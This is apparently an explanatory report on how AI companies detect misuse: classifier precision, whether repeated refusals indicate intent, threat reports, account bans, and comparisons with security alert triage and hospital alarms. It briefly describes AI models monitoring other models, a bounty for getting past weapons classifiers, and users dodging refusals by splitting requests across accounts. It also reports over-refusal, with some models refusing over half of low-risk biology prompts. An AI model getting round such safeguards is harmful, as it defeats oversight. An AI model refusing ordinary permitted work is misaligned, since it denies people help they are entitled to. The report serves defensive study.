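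The second stage helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic's first stage reads the chatbot's activations, while the second adds a separate language model that reads the text. On attempted attacks, the scores from these two methods agreed less than those from two separate language models. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

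For a detector of a given quality, fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this trade-off in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, which tested 22 language models as monitors of other models' misbehaviour. They also trained a small model on about 154,000 examples, which helped it detect similar misbehaviour but did not reliably help with new kinds. Half of their test cases were misbehaviour, so a far smaller share of the monitors' alarms would be correct on real traffic, where misbehaviour is much rarer.

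### A check against OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI tested an improved detector for images of child sexual abuse on images that its users had uploaded. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced the tool, which OpenAI offers free to organisations it has vetted, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the results. OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one and find roughly the same number of abusive images. Since the new tool would flag 52 images for every 100 flagged by the old one, precision would rise by a factor of about 1.9 (100 ÷ 52). This agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse.

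These figures don't determine the precision itself. If 30 of the old tool's 100 flags were right, precision rose from 30% to 58%, and false flags fell from 70 to 22. If only 2 were right, precision rose from 2% to just under 4%, and false flags fell from 98 to 50. The old precision can't have been much above 52%, or the new precision would exceed 100%.

Companies that tried the classifier early had results far better than the 1.8% in the example. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unidentified abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These two figures aren't comparable, because fal counted only high-confidence flags, while invideo AI counted bans, which are decisions about accounts. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

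Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in OpenAI's test. Reviewers could not discover this gap from the flags, because they never see the images the classifier misses.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and say that other makers of such classifiers release no comparable documentation, so nobody can tell whether their products do better. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press warned that without such figures, safety teams choose the wrong thresholds and assign their reviewers to the wrong places.

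### Narrow categories and suspicious groups

Narrowing the search to one kind of misuse also lowers the base rate, so precision improves only if the false positive rate falls by more. This seems possible for images of child abuse. OpenAI first compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so it needs a classifier only for new ones. Possessing such an image is also a crime in most countries, whatever the reason. A reviewer can often confirm a case from the picture, but a question about a toxin could come from someone planning a poisoning or from a pharmacist.

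Judging by Thorn's figures, the false positive rate can be much lower than the 0.05% in the example. If Thorn's 1.4 million suspected files include everything its tools flagged, the tools wrongly flagged at most 1.3 files in a million, about 1/390 of that rate.

The severity of misuse affects how many false flags are worth reading, but doesn't change precision. Runway, which makes AI video tools, reviews all flagged content by hand and made 516 reports in 2025, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Even if only 1.8% of its flags had been correct and each report had come from a single flag, it would have had about 80 flags a day to review, which one person could read in under seven hours at five minutes each.

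A company can also raise the base rate by checking only accounts it already has reason to suspect. If 1 in 100 conversations in such a group were harmful, the detector from the example would reach a precision of 95%. That calculation assumes that the detector makes no more mistakes in this group than elsewhere. If the company picked the accounts because they often discuss pathogens, many would belong to biologists, and the false positive rate might be far higher. If that rate were 5%, precision would be only 15%. The company would also miss anyone whose first sign of misuse was the harmful conversation itself.

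*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar remedy for break-ins. It notes that so few users are hackers that acting on every alarm is costly, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Under its "waiting-time policies", the security team waits for further signals before acting. Each new signal puts the user in a smaller group where hackers are more common, unless the detector is just repeating the same mistake.

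## Can repeated refusals tell more than a single one?

Several refusals on one account can be much stronger evidence than a single refusal, or hardly stronger, depending on whether each refusal reveals something the earlier ones did not. Five refusals might multiply the odds that a user means harm by about 1,000, or by only about 8.

### Five refusals, calculated twice

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 means harm, and the model is 4 times as likely to refuse a request from such a user as one from anyone else. After one refusal, the probability that the user means harm is about 0.04%. If the refusals are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the user means harm by 4, so five multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024. This raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 1,024:9,999, a probability of about 9%.

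Refusals are independent here if, among users who mean no harm, someone who has been refused once is no more likely than the others to be refused again, and the same is true among users who do mean harm.

Now suppose the user is a novelist who asks five questions about the same poison and is refused each time. If the model refuses 60% of requests from harmful users and 15% from everyone else, the first refusal still has a ratio of 4. But harmless people who have been refused once are more likely than other harmless people to be refused again, because many of them are novelists, nurses or toxicologists whose next question will probably be on the same subject. If the model refuses half of those next questions, and still refuses 60% of the harmful users' requests, the second refusal has a ratio of 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. If the remaining three refusals have the same ratio, the total is 4 × 1.2 × 1.2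 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 8.3, and the probability that the user is harmful stays under 0.1%.

| Factor for each refusal after the first | Combined ratio of five refusals | Probability that the user means harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing new) | 4 | 0.04% |
| 1.2 | 8.3 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 324 | 3.1% |
| 4 (independent) | 1,024 | 9.3% |

Seven independent refusals would be enough to make harm more likely than not, but with a factor of 1.2 it would take 44. Even the 9% figure assumes a generous starting ratio. The protein test suggested a ratio of about 2.1 for intent, and five independent refusals at that ratio would give a probability of 0.4%.

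Refusals on one account are rarely independent, since people return to the subjects they work on or worry about. In the extreme case, someone can send the same question five times and get five refusals, the last four of which add no information about what was asked. A company could test for this dependence using accounts that its reviewers have cleared. If users in that group who have had one request refused are far more likely than the others to have another refused, multiplying by the full likelihood ratio for each refusal will greatly overstate the evidence.

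### Counts and shares

A raw count of refusals also makes heavy users look suspicious. Someone who sent 220 harmless prompts would get about five refusals at the 2.3% rate that the Beam report measured on everyday prompts. The share of an account's requests that are refused is a fairer measure.

Cunningham and colleagues used such a share when they tested Anthropic's weapons classifiers by offering rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past them. To count the attempts, they included only requests from users whose classifier refusal rate was above 5%, because some participants might have been using their access for other purposes.

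That threshold is 100 times the rate at which the newest version of the system flagged ordinary traffic (0.05%). It suits a bounty programme, where nearly everyone has signed up to attack the system and a mistake only changes a total. But the threshold could leave out the best attackers if the classifiers rarely caught them.

On a public service, the same rule would single out many harmless people. An account with ten exchanges passes 5% with a single flag. If flags fell at random on 0.05% of exchanges, about 1 in 200 such accounts would have one. Requiring a minimum number of requests before the rule applies would prevent most of these false alarms, but biologists could still be singled out. Three models in *RefusalBench* refused more than half of the lowest-risk biology prompts. If the company counted the models' own refusals, a biologist could pass 5% in an ordinary week.

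### What the user does next

A reviewer can often learn more from how a user reacts to a refusal than from the number of refusals. Persistence is one warning sign, since someone who was only curious may well give up. But it mainly shows that the person badly wants the answer, as a novelist with a deadline or a nurse with a patient also would.

A change in the stated purpose is usually more telling if it contradicts the earlier one. Honest people often add context after a refusal, for example that they work in a hospital. But if an account's user claimed to be a thriller writer last week and claims to be a vet today, either one of the claims is false or two people share the account. A user may also describe a task differently without changing its substance, which a reviewer can see only by comparing the two versions.

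Requests can also become more detailed, moving from how a poison works to the dose and then to a particular person. A novelist's questions may become more detailed as the plot develops, but a novelist seldom needs a living person's home address.

Links to other accounts can add the strongest evidence, because they come from outside the conversation and an innocent interest in the subject does not explain them. In a case published by OpenAI (2025), the email address used for one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The group behind the account targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities, among others.

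Suppose that 1 in 20 users who mean harm, but only 1 in 10,000 others, share an email address or payment card with a banned account. Such a link has a ratio of 500. Combined with the novelist's ratio of 8.3, it would raise the probability of harm to about 29%, well above what five independent refusals gave. However, the link is only as reliable as the earlier ban. If the company wrongly banned a biologist who then opened a second account, the new account would look highly suspicious because of the company's own mistake.

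### Did refusals lead companies to the accounts?

AI companies publish threat reports about accounts they have banned for serious misuse. Several of these cases include refusals, but usually as evidence investigators could use once they were already looking at the account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest example, in which a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. Claude refused the user's most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. That request alone would have justified a reviewer's attention, however rare real misuse is among refused requests. Yet Anthropic first identified the user's network through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

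In another case from the same report, the role of refusals is less clear. A Turkish technology company was building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude refused or partly refused at several points, once after identifying a document as material for political defamation, and the user kept negotiating. Anthropic credits its "internal detections" with finding the account. The refusals may have contributed to those detections, but Anthropic does not say that they did.

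Anthropic credits its own detections or investigations for finding four other influence operations, again without naming refusals as the trigger. In one, a user in Bangladesh used a program to ask Claude for invented news in fixed batches, which produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The user openly called the output fake news. The evidence was in requests that Claude answered, so a log of refusals would have missed most of it.

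OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how a refused request can later help an investigation. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned on the same account and asked for help polishing a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

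The refusal did not end the user's access or prevent the campaign, which appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. But the refused plan was still useful, because its structure broadly matched the status report, and the report named a hashtag that OpenAI's investigators then found on several websites. Without the first request, investigators would have learned from the second that a campaign existed, but not that the user had tried to plan it with ChatGPT two weeks earlier.

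Among hackers, refusals seem to reveal even less. OpenAI (2025) reported that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, and that the activity it saw generally consisted of requests that looked innocuous. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. ChatGPT refused one Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious content, but the operator used several accounts to ask for pieces of code instead. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups because their users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In a case involving Korean-language malware, OpenAI found that many requests could have been for ordinary software development and took on a different significance only because of who was asking.

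These reports are weak evidence about how often refusals help companies discover misuse. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and describes them as not typical of misuse. If a refusal quickly led a reviewer to ban someone, the case would probably be too small to publish. Companies also have a reason to be vague about what triggers their detectors, since attackers read the reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways it finds misuse, and refusals could feed into the first two.

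Even so, the cases more clearly support keeping refused requests than sending each one to a reviewer. An investigator with a tip or a link to a known group can search stored refusals to see what the user asked for. Anthropic has also used software that summarises large numbers of conversations to find patterns of misuse, alongside classifiers that judge individual exchanges. These tools can help connect refused and answered requests before anyone has read the whole history.

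### Warnings, pauses and bans

A company that cannot tell whether a user is a novelist or a poisoner can still choose a response that does little harm if mistaken. If it banned every user with a 9% probability of meaning harm, about ten of every eleven bans would fall on harmless people. A warning on the same evidence would be much easier to defend.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a graduated response to attempts to obtain child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT will interrupt the attempt, warn the person of the consequences and point them towards help. The person will also lose that conversation and be locked out of the chatbot for a day, but can still reach specialist support. Further violations may lead to longer restrictions, and ultimately to account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI developed the approach with child-protection organisations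 and two academics who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

The pause applies the first time, so OpenAI acts without waiting for a pattern. A person it wrongly flags loses a conversation and a day's access, which is unpleasant but reversible. It is less clear how the last step fits OpenAI's older commitment to report even requests for such material. The new warnings may cover behaviour that falls short of what OpenAI reports under that commitment.

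A warning can also make the next attempt more informative. Suppose 30% of users who mean harm try again after a clear warning, but only 1% of innocent users do. Users who mean harm are then 30 times as likely to make a second attempt. A refusal without a warning separates the two groups much less well, because it gives innocent users no reason to stop asking. The effect would be smaller for subjects such as poisons, where a toxicologist warned by mistake would still need the information for work.

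Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. Waiting for repetition seems sensible, since the subject attracts people who are frightened, angry or writing fiction, as well as a few who are dangerous. But if every chat ended because the user was working on the same novel, the later ones add little evidence to the first.

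*OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI would notify parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's when it takes the most serious step, deactivating the teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. OpenAI is also working on alerts for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

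A parent may know at once that the conversations were for a school play, or may recognise a danger that no reviewer could see. But notifying a parent also shares a suspicion about their child outside the company, and the parent may react badly. A notice after a pause would be based on weaker evidence than one after a ban, and would presumably reach many more families.

Bans are the hardest of these steps to reverse, although users can appeal. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, users who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. Repeated attempts to get past a refusal can count as a violation of that rule even if the company never determines what the user meant to do with the answer.

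### When an account is not a person

All these methods assume that one account represents one person. This assumption often fails when a business serves all its users through a single key, the code that identifies a paying customer. If the business has 10,000 users who each send 200 harmless prompts a month, a refusal rate of 2.3% would produce 46,000 refusals a month on one account. Neither the number of refusals nor the share of prompts refused would reveal that one of those users had asked about the same target fifty times.

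The business can solve this by supplying an identifier for each end user. It can also respond itself, since it knows its users better than the AI company does. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider adding their own refusals for terms related to child abuse, and warnings for people who attempt to engage in it.

Stolen keys are a worse problem, because the refusals count against the victim. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the legitimate owners. If the company suspended an account for its refusals, it would cut off the victim while the hacker moved to another key. A sudden change in the requests from an account may be a better clue here than its total number of refusals.

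The opposite problem arises when one person has many accounts, like the user in Bangladesh who rotated through 29. In the example, five independent refusals on one account gave a probability of 9%, but if each falls on a different account, the company sees five users with a probability of 0.04% each. A ban can scatter refusals this way, because a user who returns under another name starts with a clean record. In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, the attacker had a second account. Anthropic expected the user in Bangladesh to try again and built detectors for the operation's habits. These detectors can identify a new account before it has any refusals.

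Some business customers have agreements that prevent the AI company from keeping their conversations. The company might still keep a count of refusals, but without the text it couldn't tell whether five refusals came from five unrelated requests or from five requests about the same novel. That difference changed the combined ratio from 1,024 to 8.3, so the count alone would be a poor reason to restrict anyone. The company would have to judge each exchange as it happened or rely on the customer's own records.

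Users also learn from refusals which requests go too far, and a visible warning makes this even clearer. A skilled user may get several refusals in the first week and none afterwards, while continuing the harmful work through requests that look ordinary or on another company's model. The user who targeted Takaichi described operations that already relied partly on Chinese models running on their own computers.

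## How do security teams handle large numbers of mostly false alerts?

Computer security teams have long faced a version of the problem AI companies now have. They see huge numbers of blocked attempts and automatic warnings, very few of which point to a real attack. They store most of these events, show people only a small share, and still leave many warnings unresolved.

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Its software compares network traffic and system records with rules and raises an alert when something matches. Security staff call every automatic warning an "alert", even if nobody opens it, which means that many alerts are only flags until an analyst reviews them.

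### Denied connections and failed logins

The closest counterpart to a refused request is a blocked connection or a failed login. Computers that accept connections from the internet receive these constantly, mostly from programs that try one address after another. A failed attempt leaves nothing to repair, and its log entry takes very little storage and may become useful if the same attacker later gets in. Security teams therefore tend to store these events, search them during an investigation, and alert someone only when their number or combination is unusual.

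*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) measured how common failed attacks are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre with more than 17,000 users. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts. At least 27% came from failed attacks, which software blocked without involving an analyst. Only 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. About 97% of the failed attacks were scans, in which a program checks many machines for a way in. Three-quarters of the attacking addresses were active on only one day.

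The monitor uses rules to group related failures, so an attacker's scan of 200 machines produces one alert. In a break-in in November 2021, the intruder used a captured server to guess passwords over 5,164 connections, which produced seven alerts. The intruder also made 1,069 attempts at a simple kind of web login, and each produced its own alert because no rule grouped them. The team has since added a rule to block such attempts automatically.

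A rule can also treat repeated failures as a warning sign. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) describes a rule that looks for infected machines, which often try to reach their controllers at computer-generated web addresses that do not exist. The rule raises an alert only after several failed lookups, and at most once every two minutes. It was last updated in 2014, yet it still helps to detect infections and creates almost no work.

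The commercial centre that uses this rule counts something as an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded, and it does not report most failed attacks to its customers. But Teuwen and Zambon accept two reasons to alert on a failed attack. The weakness it targets may be new, or both easy to exploit and very damaging. Or the attack may come from inside the network, which suggests that an intruder already controls a machine there. About 9,000 of the centre's 290,000 rules are "informational", which means that analysts consult their alerts as background once something else has started an investigation.

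Stored records of failed attempts helped explain the 2021 break-in. The intruder got in through a database account that had no password. When Yang and colleagues searched the year's connection records, they found that the intruder's address had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, raising one alert each time. The scans covered at least 175 machines, including the one the intruder later took over. Five scans were too ordinary to attract attention at the time, and most addresses that scan a network never return.

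### True alerts that do not matter

The best-known figure about security alerts is one person's estimate, given in an interview. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. One lead analyst told them that 99% of the team's alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them". In the terms used for AI classifiers, that is a precision of 1%, not a false positive rate of 99%. In the survey, one respondent estimated that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

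When the interviewers asked what "false" meant, analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from "benign triggers", where the rule correctly detects what its author described but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. Analysts attributed most of the alerts they had called false to benign triggers.

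*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that security staff interviewed for the study did not regard false positives as a major problem, although they complained about the number of alerts. This is possibly because they did not count alerts they saw as true but unimportant as false positives.

Other alerts come from rules that match words regardless of context. One interviewee in Alahmadi and colleagues' study had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". The same words are a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale triggered an attack alert. The team could not turn the rule off because it also detected real attacks.

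Recognising harmless alerts takes local knowledge. Yang and colleagues reviewed the alert categories with two of the centre's analysts and attributed 49% of all alerts to harmless causes, including security tests the centre had commissioned. Another 24% remained unexplained. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a test program that a member of the security team had set up but not documented.

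### How many alerts go unexamined

After automatic blocking, the research centre still had about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 143 eight-hour shifts a day.

Microsoft, whose Defender software groups customers' alerts into incidents, has published figures on how many incidents go unresolved. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports that an organisation can see up to 232 incidents a day, 51% of which are never resolved. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) gives an older estimate, as high as 67%. Both figures may include incidents that an analyst opened but didn't finish, so they don't measure how many were never looked at.

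Industry surveys give lower estimates of how many alerts are false. *Alert fatigue explained*, by the detection software vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2026 report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia in which 46% of alerts were false positives. It also cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 73% of teams named false positives as their main problem in detecting attacks. The 46% figure is compatible with the much higher estimates if the respondents did not count benign triggers and failed attacks as false.

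### Fewer alerts from the same events

Tuning means rewriting or switching off the rules that produce the most useless alerts. It can greatly reduce the workload because a few rules cause most of it. Teuwen and Zambon studied about 30 million alerts from two customers over 390 days. The security centre reported 42 incidents from them, about one for every 700,000 alerts. About 80% of the rules that produced any alerts produced fewer than one a day. An analyst then rewrote some of the noisiest rules, for example to require evidence that an attack had succeeded. Over 27 days of live use, the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts than the old ones.

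The live trial measured only the number of alerts, so Teuwen and Zambon checked for missed attacks by running both versions of the rules on a public collection of recorded attacks. The new rules still detected the successful attacks and stopped reacting to a password-guessing attack that had failed. In three of the six groups of rules they compared, broader rules written to catch several variants of an attack caused more useless work than narrower ones.

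Merging duplicates can remove even more. Among nine rules for one severe software flaw, limiting repeated alerts was associated with 99% fewer useless alerts, compared with 36% fewer for requiring evidence that an attack succeeded. But merging can discard details investigators need. At the research centre, the summary alerts for scans omitted the list of machines scanned, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target for only 52% of alerts. They recovered many of the other targets from connection logs, which the centre keeps for just two years.

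A third method links different alerts that involve the same user, machine or file into one incident. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) gives totals for 12 regions of Microsoft's service, which work out to between about 1.5 and 3.6 alerts per incident. Linking therefore shortened the queue by between a third and nearly three-quarters. Linking also lets an analyst see the steps of an attack together.

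Some centres act on alerts without review. The research centre's automatic blocking handled 45% of its alerts, but about four in ten of those had a harmless explanation, such as a scan by a security firm the centre had hired. A wrongly blocked contractor can phone the centre and ask for access, but an AI company that automatically banned users with a similar error rate would cut off many people who have no such contact.

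### Deciding what to read first

If half of all incidents stay unresolved, the order of the queue largely determines which ones. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) tested several orderings on the queues of 1,000 organisations. Security researchers read each full queue and chose the incidents that deserved attention soonest, without seeing how any method had ranked them. Sorting by arrival time put 14% of the researchers' top ten in its own top ten, little better than the 9.5% expected from a random order. Sorting by severity reached 52%, and sorting by Microsoft's new score reached 93%.

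An incident's score adds up points for its signs, such as the rule that raised the alert, the attack technique and whether a critical machine is involved. A sign adds more points if it is rare across all customers, and each repeat adds fewer points than the last. In an incident of average size, a sign that appears five times counts about 2.1 times as much as one that appears once, and it can never count three times as much, however often it appears. Repeated refusals on one account should also count for progressively less when they all concern the same subject.

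An alert's rarity alone was a poor guide to its urgency, because customers write unusual rules for unimportant events. Freitas and colleagues therefore let security experts adjust the weights by hand, mostly downwards. Without those adjustments, the score's match with the experts' top ten fell from 93% to 79%. An AI company that ranked refused requests by how unusual they were would probably need a similar correction, because unusual questions often just come from specialists.

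### What automatic triage misses

Software can also classify incidents and close those it labels harmless. This saves the most work, but a real attack mislabeled as harmless may receive no further attention.

Freitas and Gharib's 2024 study covers a model that Microsoft trained on its customers' own grading of security incidents. Customers did not grade every incident, but of those they graded across the study's 12 regions, they marked 19% as real, 35% as false and 46% as true but harmless. One region supplied GUIDE, a public dataset of a million incidents. In a test on 9,160 incidents from that region, the model graded 220 of the 1,149 real ones as false or harmless. The paper calls this error rare, at 2.4% of all incidents in the test, but it affected 19% of the real ones.

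Language models can also search an organisation's records before they judge an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company under attack, using five common ways of organising the model's work and then the paper's own design. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on two smaller sets of alerts. The table shows what each system would miss if a security centre closed every alert that system judged harmless. The shares of alerts passed to people for Microsoft's model, Claude and the second simulated company are calculated from the published results.

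| System | Alerts or incidents tested | Real ones wrongly closed | Share passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2024 model | 9,160 | 220 of 1,149 (19%) | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, five common designs | 1,247 | 40% to 70% of 225 | 8.5% to 14% |
| GPT-4.1, Tsegai and colleagues' design | 1,247 | 7 of 225 (3%) | 18% |
| The same design, second simulated company | 337 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, first set | 100 | 0 of 50 | 54% |
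| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, second set | 35 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 20% |

The common designs often failed because the model treated an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless. In one of these designs, the model closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned records. Asking the model to check its own verdict made the results worse. In one design that did this, the check corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132.

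Tsegai and colleagues instead split the work between several copies of the model. One investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a thorough search. This raised the cost to about 11 cents an alert.

The 3% figure still calls for caution because all but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scan, and the new design missed four of the other five. Most of the attack alerts were also for requests that the web server had rejected. The commercial centre that Teuwen and Zambon studied would prefer its rules to ignore such failures, so an alert that counts as a missed attack in one study would count as noise in the other.

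The test also contained far more attacks than a real network does. The new design wrongly passed on 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, the research centre's 13,800 daily alerts would produce about 160 false ones, compared with an average of about two from successful attacks. Precision would drop from 95% in the test to roughly 1%. Even so, nine people could read 160 alerts a day, while they couldn't read 13,800.

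Other results show that performance depends heavily on the model and the test. In *HESP* (2026), two larger models labelled as harmless 25% and 37% of the incidents that needed action, while smaller models left most cases undecided. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a triage agent made no mistakes, but it was tested on only six invented alerts. A common difficulty is that organisations define "harmless" differently. *HESP* reports pausing a planned test on the GUIDE dataset because the dataset's labels reflect each organisation's policy.

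Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could seldom give a correct reason. With so few participants, the percentage is only a rough guide. For an AI company, the lack of correct reasons may matter more than the wrong verdicts, since a user who appeals against a ban needs to know what the reviewer relied on.

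Better triage cannot catch an attack that never raised an alert. Yang and colleagues compared 11 successful attacks with the alerts and found that four had raised no relevant ones. Users or other tools discovered those four instead. Microsoft now runs an agent that investigates incidents for signs of further malicious activity. It raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it examined. Customers graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 80% to be correct.

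### The Target breach

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card data. Target had bought a $1.6 million detection tool from the security company FireEye some months earlier. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the tool detected the malicious software and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

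Detection, review and the first escalation all worked, but the people with the authority to act did not treat the correct warning as urgent. A better detector would not have helped. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the people who received the warning may have been sceptical of it, as people tend to become when most alarms are false.

The tool could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Many centres do the same, because automatic deletion could disrupt the business when an alarm is false. Their caution is reasonable, but it means someone has to act on each real alarm. The breach is a poor argument for sending people more alerts, since one more alert would have gone into the same queue.

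### Where the comparison with AI refusals fails

A security team watches its own organisation's systems and can check what happened. Teuwen and Zambon describe a rule that reports attempts to open the administrator page of a program called ColdFusion. Most of its false alerts concerned machines that did not run ColdFusion, which a team can check against a list of its software. The server's reply also shows whether it granted access. An AI company usually has only the conversation to help it work out why someone asked about a poison.

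Security teams can ignore many failed attacks because they can often see whether an attack succeeded. The equivalent policy for an AI company would be to store the requests its model refused and alert someone to the harmful ones it answered. That would direct reviewers to the cases where the model may have helped. But a refusal shows only that this model did not help. The company cannot see whether the person found the answer elsewhere, and if they did, any harm will happen outside the systems it monitors.

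Some security firms monitor other organisations' networks, which puts them in a position closer to that of an AI company. Analysts at these firms told Alahmadi and colleagues that they struggle to judge alarms when customers withhold details of their systems. One interviewee said that such analysts tend to report too much for fear of missing something. The customer can at least reply that the activity was expected, whereas a chatbot user seldom gets to explain before a reviewer decides. The reviewer may also have no way to check the explanation.

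Security teams also eventually find out which warnings were real. The research centre had reports on 227 successful attacks over two decades, and its recent investigations took an average of 53 days. Tuning and automatic closure both depend on knowing which past alerts were false. An AI company rarely learns what a user went on to do, so it can merge duplicate alerts more safely than it can close cases automatically. A business that runs an AI agent on its own computers is better placed because it can inspect the files the agent tried to change and ask the employee who gave the instructions.

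## Do reviewers stop noticing when most alerts are false?

People respond less to alerts when most are false, but they may still notice them. Alarm fatigue is the usual name for this decline, and Alahmadi and colleagues suspected something like it in the Target breach. A reviewer can miss a real alert for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

| Explanation | What the reviewer does | Remedy |
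|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Gives an alert little weight because alerts like it are usually false | More accurate alerts, or enough information to check each one |
| Overload | Never reaches the alert, or has only seconds to spend on it | Fewer alerts or more reviewers |
| Lapse of attention | Looks at the alert without taking it in | Breaks, shorter sessions, or a program that does not tire |

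Discounting alarms can be rational. If 99 in 100 alarms were false, a nurse who treated every one as an emergency would neglect other patients. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises experiments in which operators were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and responded to it about that often. When operators had too little information to check an alarm, they tended to respond to every alarm or ignore them all.

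### How nurses respond to hospital alarms

Much of the concern about alarm fatigue comes from hospitals. In 2010 the American press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 461 patients' monitors produced 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of an abnormal heart rhythm and found 88.8% were false.

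One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45% of the alarms Drew and colleagues checked. About 80% or more of the other patients' alarms were still false. The false share also varied by type of alarm, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. A nurse who learned these differences could reasonably run to a ventricular fibrillation alarm but finish another task before answering an alarm for that slow heartbeat. But the researchers did not measure how staff responded, so their figures describe the conditions for alarm fatigue without showing that it occurred.

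In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital over 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter it or look in after a potentially critical alarm. They compared these times with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had required no action.

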